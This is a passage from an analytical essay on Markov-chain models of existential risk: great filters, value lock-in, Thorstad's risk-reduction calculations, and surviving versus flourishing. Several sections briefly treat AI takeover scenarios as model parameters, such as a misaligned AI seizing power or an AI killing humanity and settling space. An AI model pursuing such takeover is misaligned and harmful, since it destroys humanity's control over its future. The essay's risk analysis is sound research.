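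An endless series of filters would be much worse. If each had the same risk, the risks would sum to infinity, and no civilisation would last for ever, even if the eras between filters were perfectly safe.

In a chain, a new filter is a move from security back to the perilous state. Suppose that secure civilisations in the running example cannot go extinct directly but have a 1% chance each century of returning to the perilous state. Of those that return, 37.5% go extinct before reaching security again. The effect is similar to a 0.375% risk of extinction per century in the secure state. Humanity could expect about 174 further centuries, compared with 65 if the 1% were a risk of extinction.

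A constant chance of falling back suits dangers that could return at any time, such as rivalry between great powers. It does not suit the death of the Sun, which astronomers can roughly date, so Muñoz Morán's eras of fixed length work better there.

### Events that cancel the effect of present actions

Tarsney asks how long an action today will keep making a difference. In his main example, someone spends $1 million on reducing existential risk, which slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists 1,000 years from now. If the money makes that difference, the difference lasts until what Tarsney calls an *exogenous nullifying event*, after which the world is in the same state whether or not anyone spent the money.

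These events can be negative or positive. A negative event destroys the civilisation after all, for example through a war, a lethal pathogen or vacuum decay. A positive event creates a civilisation where there would otherwise have been none. For example, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might settle this part of the universe.

If the two kinds of event together happen at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). This shrinks the expected benefit at each later date, as a discount rate would. Tarsney keeps the rate constant partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring the case for protecting the distant future. His calculation also starts 1,000 years from now, when any time of perils would probably be over.

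The rate is very hard to estimate. Tarsney thinks the annual rate is below 1% for catastrophes and no more than one in a million for replacement civilisations. But he cannot rule out a combined rate so low that it would hardly matter over 100 trillion years. Plausible estimates of how often alien civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

Tarsney therefore calculates how low the rate must be for the $1 million to do more good than the same sum spent on public health in poor countries. If humanity never settles other stars and produces the same value every year, the limit is about 1.2 in 100 million per year. If it spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the limit is 1.35 in 10,000. Muñoz Morán's default of one in 10,000 is slightly below the second limit but more than 8,000 times the first.

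Space settlement matters so much because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. When the rate of remaining risk is ten times lower, the benefit lasts about ten times as long and can extend to up to 1,000 times as many stars, so it can be 10,000 times as large.

Both limits assume that the $1 million raises the chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by two in 100 trillion, a deliberately low figure. If the increase were instead one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supported 100 times as much value as it does today, the limit would be 0.6% per year, even for a civilisation that never left the solar system.

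Uncertainty about the rate again favours the optimistic cases. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that the rate is one in a million per year or lower. With Tarsney's other low estimates, these probabilities are enough to make the $1 million worth about 47 times as much as public health spending. Tarsney finds it troubling that the conclusion can depend on such small probabilities.

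The two models cover different later events.

| Later event | Great filters model | Tarsney's model |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe in an otherwise safe period | Yes, through the low risk between filters | Yes, as a negative event |
| A new period of high danger | Yes, as another filter | Only by raising the average rate |
| Another civilisation replacing an extinct humanity | No, because extinction ends all value | Yes, as a positive event |

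A chain's post-peril risk should include only the negative events, because a replacement does not shorten humanity's survival. But if the replacement would be about as valuable as humanity, someone estimating the benefit of preventing extinction should add the rate of replacement to that risk.

The rate also depends on the action's aim. Tarsney suspects it is higher for reforms to institutions or social values than for preventing extinction, because later generations could more easily undo such reforms, or make them anyway if nobody had earlier.

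## How beliefs about value lock-in change the numbers

A modeller who expects AI to make values or institutions permanent has to change several parameters of the chain together. Some changes make the future look better and others worse.

A modeller needs separate probabilities for different kinds of lock-in, because lock-in can be good or bad. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues at Forethought, defines lock-in by how much less uncertain the long-run outcome becomes, so even human extinction counts. Someone who gives a 30% chance of lock-in this century could therefore be predicting security, oppression, extinction or a mixture. The figures below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

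| Belief | Parameter | Change in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad regimes would never fall | Chance that the oppressive order breaks down each century | From 20% to 0% |
| AI would bring a stable outcome sooner | Exit rates to security and to oppression | From 25% and 5% to 50% and 10% |
| Whoever controls the AI decides what becomes permanent | Division of exits between security and oppression | From 5 to 1 to some other ratio |
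| The AI could itself destroy humanity | Extinction risk during the perils | From 15% to 30% per century |
| Permanent rules would prevent later disasters | Post-peril risk | From 1% to 0.01% per century |

### Closing the way out of bad regimes

No totalitarian government has yet lasted much longer than a lifetime. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* lists three things that have brought such governments down: war, resistance at home, and the problem of replacing a leader who dies. The Nazis ruled for only 12 years because Germany lost a war. Finnveden and colleagues add a fourth threat, new technology, which can favour different values. Farming, for example, probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. A world government with loyal AI might be safe from all four.

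In the running example so far, the oppressive order has had a 20% chance of breaking down each century, and 62.5% of civilisations end up secure while 37.5% go extinct. If the order never breaks down, 55.6% end up secure, 33.3% go extinct and 11.1% remain oppressed for ever. Extinction also becomes less likely because some of the civilisations that stay oppressed would otherwise have escaped, returned to the perils and died out.

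The modeller needs reasons to think both that an oppressive regime would arise and that it would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the two by writing the risk of existential catastrophe as *p* × (1 − *Q*), where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that it turns out not to be existential. Suppose half of all oppressive regimes are permanent and the rest eventually fall, so *Q* is 50%. Then only 2.5% of perilous civilisations become trapped each century, and the final chances are 58.8% for security, 35.3% for extinction and 5.9% for permanent oppression.

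A dictator who could stay in power forever might still give up that power later or reflect carefully on what to do with it, as MacAskill points out in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. However, MacAskill thinks dictatorship makes such reflection less likely.

The 5% chance of entering the oppressive state each century is probably too high if the state includes only totalitarian governments. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%, in what it calls a highly simplified calculation. A totalitarian government would have to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. If the technology makes this possible and a dictator tries, 80,000 Hours gives the attempt a 5% chance of success. The chance of success is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so reducing it again for that reason would count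 the resistance twice.

Bryan Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. For 5% of civilisations in the running example to end up under permanent oppression, the entry rate has to be about 2.1% per century. Spreading the 5% evenly over ten centuries gives only about 0.5% per century, which is too low because most civilisations leave the period of high risk within two centuries, so few remain to be taken over later. At an entry rate of 1% per century, the final chances are 61.0% for security, 36.6% for extinction and 2.4% for permanent oppression.

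Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, distinguishes regimes that people run largely without AI, regimes that people run with AI's help, and regimes that AI leads. A misaligned AI that took power but kept humans alive would probably also belong in the oppressive state, so the total rate of entry into that state could be well above an estimate that counts only human dictators.

### Reaching a permanent outcome sooner

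In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. He thinks AGI could compress the remaining changes into years or decades, so history might settle into a lasting state soon.

In the chain, this raises the rates of both the good exit and the bad one. The next table shows what happens if both rates double, and then if AI also doubles the risk of extinction.

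| Assumption | Secure, oppressive and extinct each century | Finally secure | Finally extinct | Oppressed for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppression is permanent | 25%, 5%, 15% | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Both exits also double | 50%, 10%, 15% | 66.7% | 20% | 13.3% |
| Extinction risk doubles as well | 50%, 10%, 30% | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |

Doubling the rates of both exits from the dangerous period, to security and to permanent oppression, helps because civilisations spend an average of 1.3 centuries in danger instead of 2.2. Most of the civilisations this saves from extinction become secure. But one in six survivors still ends up oppressed, so permanent oppression also becomes more common.

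When the extinction risk doubles too, the original chances return. If *s*, *o* and *e* are the chances per century of moving to security, oppression and extinction, the final chance of security is *s* / (*s* + *o* + *e*). Multiplying all three by the same number leaves this fraction unchanged. Only the speed differs, with 90% of civilisations reaching a permanent outcome within a century instead of 45%. (In a chain with century-long steps, the three rates could not triple, because they would add up to 135%. The modeller would have to use shorter steps.)

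If AI will settle humanity's fate quickly, the chance of security rises only if AI speeds up the good exit by a larger factor than it speeds up the two bad outcomes combined. Expecting a quick outcome is therefore not in itself a reason for optimism or pessimism. I think this is easy to miss because people often argue separately for a high exit rate and a high risk from AI, although both depend on how powerful the AI is.

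### Dividing the exits between good and bad

A modeller may be confident that something will become permanent but have no idea what it will be. MacAskill argues that if lock-in will happen either way, people should push towards open-minded, morally exploratory values rather than narrow-minded ones (*What We Owe the Future*, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). In the chain, such a push changes how the exits are divided but not their total.

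Suppose that 60% of perilous civilisations reach some permanent outcome each century and 15% go extinct. Whatever the division, 80% eventually avoid extinction.

| Secure and oppressive exits per century | Finally secure | Oppressed for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 5% | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| 50% and 10% | 66.7% | 13.3% |
| 40% and 20% | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| 30% and 30% | 40% | 40% |

Cutting the chance of the bad exit from 10% to 5%, and adding the difference to the good one, raises the chance of security from 66.7% to 73.3%. Getting the same improvement from extinction risk alone would require cutting it from 15% to about 8.2% per century. Nobody has good evidence about how exits would divide between good and bad, so that division should be given as wide a range as the extinction risk.

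Futures within the secure state can also differ greatly in value. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill separates Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value, from Flourishing, how good the future is if humanity survives. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* quotes his example, in which raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of the best possible is as good as removing all risk of not surviving. This holds if the risk is 20%, since 80% of 12.5% equals 100% of 10%. If most safe futures are that far from the best, a modeller who gives them all the same value will miss most of what lock-in could change.

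### Lowering the risk after exit

All the changes so far have kept the chance of reaching security between 40% and about 73%. The risk in the secure state can have a much larger effect on how many secure centuries humanity can expect. If oppression is permanent, the chance of reaching security is 55.6%. With a risk of 1% per century, the secure state lasts 100 centuries on average, so humanity can expect about 56 secure centuries. If permanent rules lower the risk to 0.01%, the average rises to 10,000 centuries and the expected number to about 5,560.

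A higher chance of security could not produce anything close to this hundredfold increase. A modest belief that lock-in makes a civilisation much more durable can therefore outweigh a strong belief that it makes bad outcomes more likely, at least for someone who counts only secure centuries.

But the methods that protect a good society from disaster would protect an oppressive one just as well. Suppose that the oppressive society can end only through extinction, and that its risk of extinction is the same as the secure state's. The next table shows the value of security minus the harm of oppression, counting a secure century as one unit.

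| | Risk of 1% per century | Risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Expected secure centuries | 56 | 5,560 |
| Expected oppressive centuries | 11 | 1,110 |
| Total value, if oppression is as bad as security is good | 44 | 4,440 |
| Total value, if oppression is ten times as bad as security is good | −56 | −5,560 |

Lowering the risk multiplies the total by a hundred but does not change its sign. In this example, secure civilisations are five times as common as oppressive ones, so the total is positive only if a century of oppression is less than five times as bad as a century of security is good. A modeller who thinks oppression could be worse than that should want oppressive regimes to be fragile.

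Lock-in can also make a society safer and slightly worse. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. The paper divides the effect of an action *x* into two parts, where *P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, *K* is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, and *b* stands for the world without the action:

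change in value = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

If the value of the future is set at 1, greater safety adds 0.01 and lower quality subtracts 0.05. The government therefore makes the future worse by 0.04, although anyone who looked only at existential risk would support it.

That result depends on the 1% risk being limited to one century. If civilisation would otherwise face a 1% risk in every century, it would last 100 centuries on average. A world government that lowered the risk to 0.01% per century would extend that average to 10,000 centuries, each worth 95% as much, so the future would be 95 times as valuable. This comparison overstates the government's benefit if people would soon have found a less oppressive way to reduce the risk. A modeller therefore cannot judge such a lock-in without deciding how long the danger would otherwise have lasted.

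### Separate states before and after AGI

The chain has so far allowed AI to bring security in any century. Arepo proposes having two copies of every state, one for before AGI and one for after, so that a direct jump from the perils to security would be possible only when AGI arrives. After that, security could come only through slower routes, such as settling other planets.

This design assumes that the danger from AGI eventually ends. Arepo argues that if a friendly AGI did not remove the danger from hostile ones, either a more secure kind of AGI would do so or a hostile one would eventually succeed. This is true if the risk stays constant, but if it kept falling quickly enough, a hostile AGI might never succeed even without a more secure kind. Arepo's possible outcomes also don't include a permanent bad regime, so anyone interested in lock-in has to add one.

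The following table does this for the running example. It assumes AGI arrives this century and uses the original chances for that century only. In later centuries, the extinction risk is lower because AI is less of a danger, but the chance of becoming secure is also much lower.

| | Secure | Oppressed for ever | Extinct | Still in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The century in which AGI arrives | 25% | 5% | 15% | 55% |
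| Each later century | 4% | 1% | 5% | 90% |
| Final chances | 47% | 10.5% | 42.5% | 0% |

Of the 55% still in danger after the first century, 40% later become secure. This adds 22 percentage points to the initial 25%, for a total of 47%, compared with 55.6% if the first row applied in every century. Although the extinction risk falls by two-thirds after AGI, humanity is still more likely to go extinct in the end because the exit rate falls even further.

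The existing calculators do not have these extra states, but users can approximate them. Arepo suggests raising the extinction risk in the middle and later parts of the current perils, without changing it for civilisations that rebuild after a collapse. Someone who expects AI to lock in the outcome one way or the other can also set the chance of settling several planets to zero and raise the chance of jumping directly from the perils to security, which is zero by default. Users also have to decide whether to count a future in which conscious AI replaces humanity as extinction, security or neither.

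### When lock-in is temporary or incomplete

Lock-in does not have to last forever or affect everyone. Formation Research defines it as a feature of the world staying the same, within reasonable margins, from one date until a much later one. By this definition, the Great Wall of China is locked in. A modeller can represent a long but finite lock-in with a small chance of breakdown each century. If that chance is 0.01%, an oppressive order lasts a million years on average.

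Such an order always falls eventually, so it does not change the final odds. The modeller should therefore also give the expected time in each state. A fixed limit on the length of any regime matters less. The competition from aliens that Hanson expects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* is about ten million centuries away, so it makes little difference unless the chance of breakdown per century is close to one in ten million or lower.

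Lock-in can also cover only part of the world. MacAskill notes in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that one country could use AGI to make its own institutions permanent, which would shape the long-run future if that country later dominated the others or kept a stable share of power. 80,000 Hours thinks that a totalitarian takeover of a single powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to affect the long run. *Beyond Existential Risk* extends this to space, which might be divided between groups with very different values.

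The simplest way to include a division like this is to add an end state with an intermediate value. If oppressive groups held a fifth of all resources forever, and did as much harm with each unit as other groups did good with theirs, the future would be worth 60% (80% − 20%) as much as one in which everyone was secure.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that accompanies the paper, doubts that intermediate cases are common. The commenter thinks most lasting lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value humanity could otherwise have had, so they would be existential catastrophes. They accept that an even division of the universe between a good civilisation and a bad one would be an exception. If the commenter is right, a chain with only good and bad end states is accurate enough. I would still include at least one intermediate state, since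 it takes little work and the modeller can give it a low probability.

### Keeping the choice open

Some proposals aim to make society stable without settling its values. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major treaties, such as those on the rights of digital beings, should expire unless governments renew them, and that countries could temporarily ban claims on resources in space. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) proposes starting with very short commitments. The country leading in AI could pause development for a month, then decide whether it needed another. Or it could invite every country to a month-long convention, which might adopt a one-year constitution while negotiations continued. Each extension would give people more time to think and better AI advice.

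One commenter on the proposal said that a series of constitutions lasting a month, then a year, then longer could gradually lead to lock-in. They also noted that rulers who want power have a steady motive to extend it, whereas people's desire to keep deliberating might change. Another commenter warned that supporters of rapid AI progress might oppose even a month's pause if they expected it to be extended. Both concerns are good reasons to include a chance that a temporary arrangement ends badly.

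In the chain, this kind of arrangement is an open state between the perils and the permanent outcomes, much like MacAskill's viatopia. Suppose the 30% of perilous civilisations that would otherwise reach security or permanent oppression each century enter the open state instead. Each century after that, 18% of those in the open state settle on a good permanent outcome, 2% fall into a bad one and 1% go extinct.

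| | Good permanent outcome | Bad permanent outcome | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open state | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Open state, 1% extinction risk per century | 57.1% | 6.3% | 36.5% |
| Open state, 5% extinction risk per century | 48.0% | 5.3% | 46.7% |

At a 1% risk, the delay nearly halves the chance of a bad permanent outcome, but the chance of a good one rises only slightly, because some civilisations die out while deciding. If the risk in the open state is above 1.6% per century, the delay makes a good outcome less likely. Time to reflect is therefore most valuable to a society that is already quite safe.

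Keeping a society open may require some permanent rules. Formation Research gives the example of a rule that nobody may ever ban criticism, which would leave people free to question every other rule. The United States Constitution already does something similar. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill observes that it has preserved liberal values, in modified but recognisable form, for over 250 years. He thinks AI-enforced institutions based on those values could preserve them for much longer.

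Protections like these would reduce the chance of leaving the open state for a bad outcome. If they cut it from 2% to 0.5% per century, and the extinction risk stayed at 1%, the chance of a good permanent outcome would rise from 57.1% to 61.5%. But the institution that enforces them would need a lot of power, and 80,000 Hours warns that totalitarians could capture global institutions built to manage catastrophic risks. If that danger raised the chance of a bad outcome to 4% per century, the chance of a good permanent outcome would fall to 52.2%, which is lower than with no open state.

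## Working out what reducing risk is worth

The calculations so far estimate humanity's chances, but a government or donor also needs to know how much good a given reduction in risk would do. Thorstad calculates this in *High risk, low reward* in units of *v*, the value of one century of human life at today's level.

### A constant risk

Suppose the risk is *r* in every century, each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and nothing after a catastrophe has any value. The future is then worth *v* times the expected number of further centuries, or *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This is 4*v* at a risk of 20% per century and 999*v* at 0.1%.

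Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and has no effect on later risks. The chance that it saves humanity is *fr*. If it does, humanity gains this century, worth *v*, and an expected later future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The value of the action is therefore:

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk. When the risk is higher, the action is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one extra century.

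Thorstad uses this result to argue against the view that tiny reductions in risk have astronomical value. Removing a trillionth of this century's risk is worth a trillionth of the century's value. If ten billion people live during the century, that is a hundredth of one life, so lifting a few people out of poverty might do more good.

Halving a large risk is presumably harder than halving a small one, so comparing equal fractions may seem unfair. Comparing equal percentage-point reductions instead makes reducing risk look less valuable when the risk is high. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* if the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* if it is 2%.

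### A safe future after the perils

The result changes if the danger ends. Suppose the risk per century is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and much lower afterwards. Let V_SAFE be the value of the safe future. If the later risk is *r*ₗ per century, V_SAFE is *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ, which is 9,999*v* when *r*ₗ is 0.01%.

The action still saves humanity with probability *fr*. Humanity must then survive the other *N* − 1 perilous centuries to reach safety, so the action is worth:

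*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × V_SAFE

The first term is the value of the extra time in the perilous period, which is at most *fv*. The second is the value of a better chance of reaching safety. The next table gives Thorstad's results for cutting risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, in this century only.

| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
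| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, the action is worth 160 centuries, 1,600 times its value under a constant risk. (The paper's text gives the later risk for this figure as 0.1%, but the 0.01% in its table is correct.) If the perils last fifty centuries, the safe future adds almost nothing to the action's value, because humanity would almost certainly not reach it.

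Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have left.

### When high risk makes action more valuable

Thorstad's general lesson is that pessimism about risk weakens the case for reducing it, but this is not always true if the perilous period is short. With V_SAFE fixed, the second term depends on the risk only through *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1). Its slope is zero when 1 − *r* = (*N* − 1)*r*, so the term rises with risk up to *r* = 1/*N* and falls beyond it. The peak is at a risk of 50% for two perilous centuries, 20% for five and 2% for fifty.

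The following table gives the full value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, with a later risk of 0.01%.

| Length of the perils | 1% risk per century | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10*v* | 50*v* | 200*v* | 500*v* |
| 2 centuries | 10*v* | 48*v* | 160*v* | 250*v* |
| 5 centuries | 10*v* | 41*v* | 82*v* | 31*v* |
| 10 centuries | 9*v* | 32*v* | 27*v* | 1*v* |
| 50 centuries | 6*v* | 4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

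Someone who expects the perils to last two centuries should therefore value the action 16 times as much at a risk of 20% as at 1%. The value rises because the action removes a fixed fraction of the risk, which amounts to more percentage points when the risk is higher. If the action instead removed one percentage point, and the perils still lasted two centuries, it would be worth about 99*v* at a risk of 1% and 80*v* at 20%. So whether pessimists have more reason to act depends partly on whether a percentage point is easier to remove from a large risk than from a small one. It may well be, since people would make the easiest improvements first.

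In the running example, the perils have no fixed end, and civilisations in danger have a 25% chance of becoming secure each century. Cutting the 15% extinction risk by a tenth for one century saves 1.5% of civilisations, of which 62.5% later become secure. With a post-peril risk of 0.01%, the cut is worth about 94 centuries. It would be worth about 10 if the extinction risk were 1%, and 167 if it were 50%. In this model, the value of the cut rises with the extinction risk without peaking, because survivors always have a 25% chance of reaching safety in the next century.

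### When later centuries are worth more

Future centuries could have more people, living better lives, than this one. Thorstad tries several rates of growth, returning to a constant risk. If value grows linearly, the tenth century from now is worth 10*v*. If it grows with the square or the cube of time, that century is worth 100*v* or 1,000*v*. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* becomes:

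- *fv*/*r* with linear growth
- *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*² with quadratic growth
- *fv*(*r*² − 6*r* + 6)/*r*³ with cubic growth

| Value of a 10% cut | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

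Growth makes every reduction in risk more valuable, and far more so when the risk is low. With quadratic growth, the cut is worth about 11,000 times as much at a risk of 0.2% as at 20%, because most of the value lies in distant centuries that a high-risk civilisation is unlikely to reach.

Cubic growth could happen if humanity settled space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad doubts this, partly because demographers expect the population to shrink and partly because the expansion would have to start soon to help much. He rejects endless exponential growth altogether, since income per person growing at 2.1% per year from $12,000 would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries. Such growth would also make the calculation useless. Value would grow about eightfold per century, so even with a 20% risk per century, each century's expected value would be more than six times the previous one's,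 and the total would be infinite.

Muñoz Morán combines growth in value with a time of perils and adds logistic growth, which is fast at first and then levels off at a ceiling. This is more realistic because a civilisation can reach only a limited amount of matter. If value stays constant, an action that lowers the annual risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years is worth about three days of the world as it is today. The same action is worth about 8,600 years with logistic growth and about 55,000 years with cubic growth. The cubic result is about six million times the constant-value result, although Muñoz Morán's summary puts the ratio at 11 million. The growth assumption matters more here than any plausible disagreement about present risk.

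### How long the reduction lasts

An action may also lower the risk in later centuries. Under a constant risk, removing all danger for the next *N* centuries is worth *Nv*. Cutting the risk by a fraction *f* in every future century is worth:

*f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*

If the risk is 20%, permanently cutting it by 10% is worth only 0.56*v*, and permanently cutting it by 90% is worth 45*v*. If the risk is 1%, a permanent 10% cut is worth 11*v*. Making a small cut permanent multiplies its value by about 1/*r*, which is 5 at a risk of 20% and 100 at 1%.

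Thorstad applies this to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost of saving lives by spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed that the spending would permanently lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its level, and that humanity would otherwise last a million years with ten billion people. In one of their three models, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculates this cost to allow for other existential risks, and then for an effect that lasts only one century.

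| Total existential risk per century | Cost per year of life, permanent effect | Cost if the effect lasts one century |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as in the original | $18–50 | Not calculated |
| 1% | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 |
| 20% | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Biosecurity costs hundreds of times more on the figures in the bottom row.

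But these calculations assume that the total risk never falls. If it were 20% for two centuries and 0.01% after that, with the same limit of a million years, the one-century effect would cost about $35 to $99 per year of life, slightly less than Thorstad's benchmark. Assumptions about when the danger ends can therefore change the estimated cost a thousandfold, even if the spending reduces risk this century by the same amount.

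Muñoz Morán calls the length of an action's effect its *persistence*, and measures it in years. A law limiting the computing power available for AI might last five years before a new government repealed it, while a shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands. In the worked example with a 20% risk over the next century, halving the risk for the first five years raises humanity's expected future from 5,117 years to 5,145 if the universe ends after 10,000 years. The action removes about 0.56 percentage points of risk, and 0.56% of 5,117 years is about 29 years, close to the 28-year gain.

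The table shows how persistence affects the value of lowering the annual risk by one ten-thousandth of its level. It gives this value in days of the world as it is today, assuming that value does not grow over time.

| Persistence | Constant risk | Time of perils |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 days | 0.6 days |
| 5 years | 0.2 days | 3.2 days |
| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days |
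| 2,000 years | 16 days | 114 days |

The value of an action that reduces existential risk rises almost in proportion to how long its effect lasts, for the first 50 years. After that, each extra year adds less, because civilisation may no longer exist to benefit from it. In a time of perils, there is also much less risk left to remove once the perils are over. A second dangerous period lowers the value of actions with brief effects, but makes an action whose effect lasts 2,000 years about 22% more valuable, because it reduces the risk in both periods.

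Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions have effects that last longer than 50 years. New technology or politics may undo them, and somebody else might have taken the same step later anyway. If an action lowers the risk for ten years, but another group would have done the same in year five, it is unclear how many of those years the first group should take credit for. The 50-year limit is a hypothesis, not a measurement, and Rethink Priorities recommends more research on how long the effects of real interventions last.

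A long-lasting reduction in risk would still be worth much more than a brief one, if someone could achieve it. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for five perilous centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. Cutting the risk by a tenth in all five perilous centuries is worth about 431*v*, compared with 82*v* for cutting it in this century alone. Permanently cutting only the post-peril risk by a tenth would be worth about 364*v*, but few actions today could plausibly do that, except perhaps by shaping institutions that become permanent.

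### Surviving and flourishing

In all these results, surviving futures differ in value only because of growth. MacAskill drops that assumption by multiplying *S*, the chance that humanity survives this century, by *F*, how well it flourishes if it survives. He measures *F* as a share of the value of the best feasible future, meaning one better than 99.99% of the futures that might happen.

Suppose that *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's view. Making survival certain would add 2% of the best feasible value, because in a fifth of cases it would save a future worth 10% of that value. Making every surviving future the best feasible one would add 72%.

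| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best feasible future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98% | 9,801 |

These ratios compare the sizes of two problems but don't measure how much progress anyone could make on either. Nobody has a plan for reaching the best feasible future. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, who wrote the technical supplement, guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected. They also say that if their case fails, it is probably because such work is too hard.

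Thorstad's formula also allows a more limited comparison between improving the safe future and reducing risk this century. Permanently improving the safe future by a fraction *g* adds (1 − *r*)^*N* × *g* × V_SAFE. This equals the main benefit of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* when *g* = *fr*/(1 − *r*). If the risk is 20%, a permanent 2.5% improvement is therefore as good as cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. This result does not depend on how long the perils last, because humanity has to survive them to benefit from either action.

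MacAskill and Trammell also argue that the futures people save from catastrophe are likely to be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk is 2% and *F* is 19%. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and *F* is 1%. The average risk is therefore 20%, and the average *F* is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the expected value of *F* is only 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what it would be worth if the expected value of *F* were 10%.

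The correlation could also go the other way. If AI can achieve much more with a given amount of computing than people now expect, it might be both more dangerous and able to create a better future. MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is weaker, but accept that this is debatable. Either way, multiplying an average risk by an average future value can give the wrong answer, so the modeller should calculate the action's value in each possible world before averaging.

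### Who might replace humanity

Thorstad's formula also gives extinction a value of zero, although another species or aliens might replace humanity. If each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, this part of the universe has only a 25% chance of staying empty. If the replacement would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than if nothing could replace humanity. MacAskill gives this figure as an example in *Persistent Path-Dependence*.

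More generally, if the chance of replacement is *q* and the replacement is worth *k* times as much as a human future, the modeller should multiply the long-run benefit of preventing extinction by 1 − *qk*. With *q* at 75%, this changes the 160*v* from Thorstad's table as follows.

| Value of the replacement, compared with a human future | Value of the 10% cut in risk |
|---|---|
| None | 160*v* |
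| Half as good | 100*v* |
| Equally good | 40*v* |
| Twice as good | −80*v* |

The last row shows why MacAskill thinks supporters of preventing extinction must believe that a replacement would not be much better than humanity. Another species would also have to survive its own time of perils, which is a reason to set *k* below one.

The discount depends on how humanity dies. A pandemic that killed only people would leave other mammals that could evolve to take humanity's place, whereas a disaster that made the Earth uninhabitable would leave only aliens to do so. An AI that killed everyone might settle space itself and keep aliens out too. Lukas Finnveden estimates that other civilisations would eventually reach about 70% of the space that humanity could settle, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact…*. If aliens are as good as humans, and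 space ruled by a misaligned AI is worth no more than empty space, then preventing an AI takeover is about three times as good as preventing simple extinction.

The forum post *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* similarly concludes that if other spacefaring civilisations would be as good as ours, people concerned about the long run should give less priority to nuclear war and pandemics, and more to making sure that any civilisation humanity builds has aligned AI. This seems right if the premise is true, but nobody knows what aliens value or whether any are close enough to matter.

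### Replies to Thorstad

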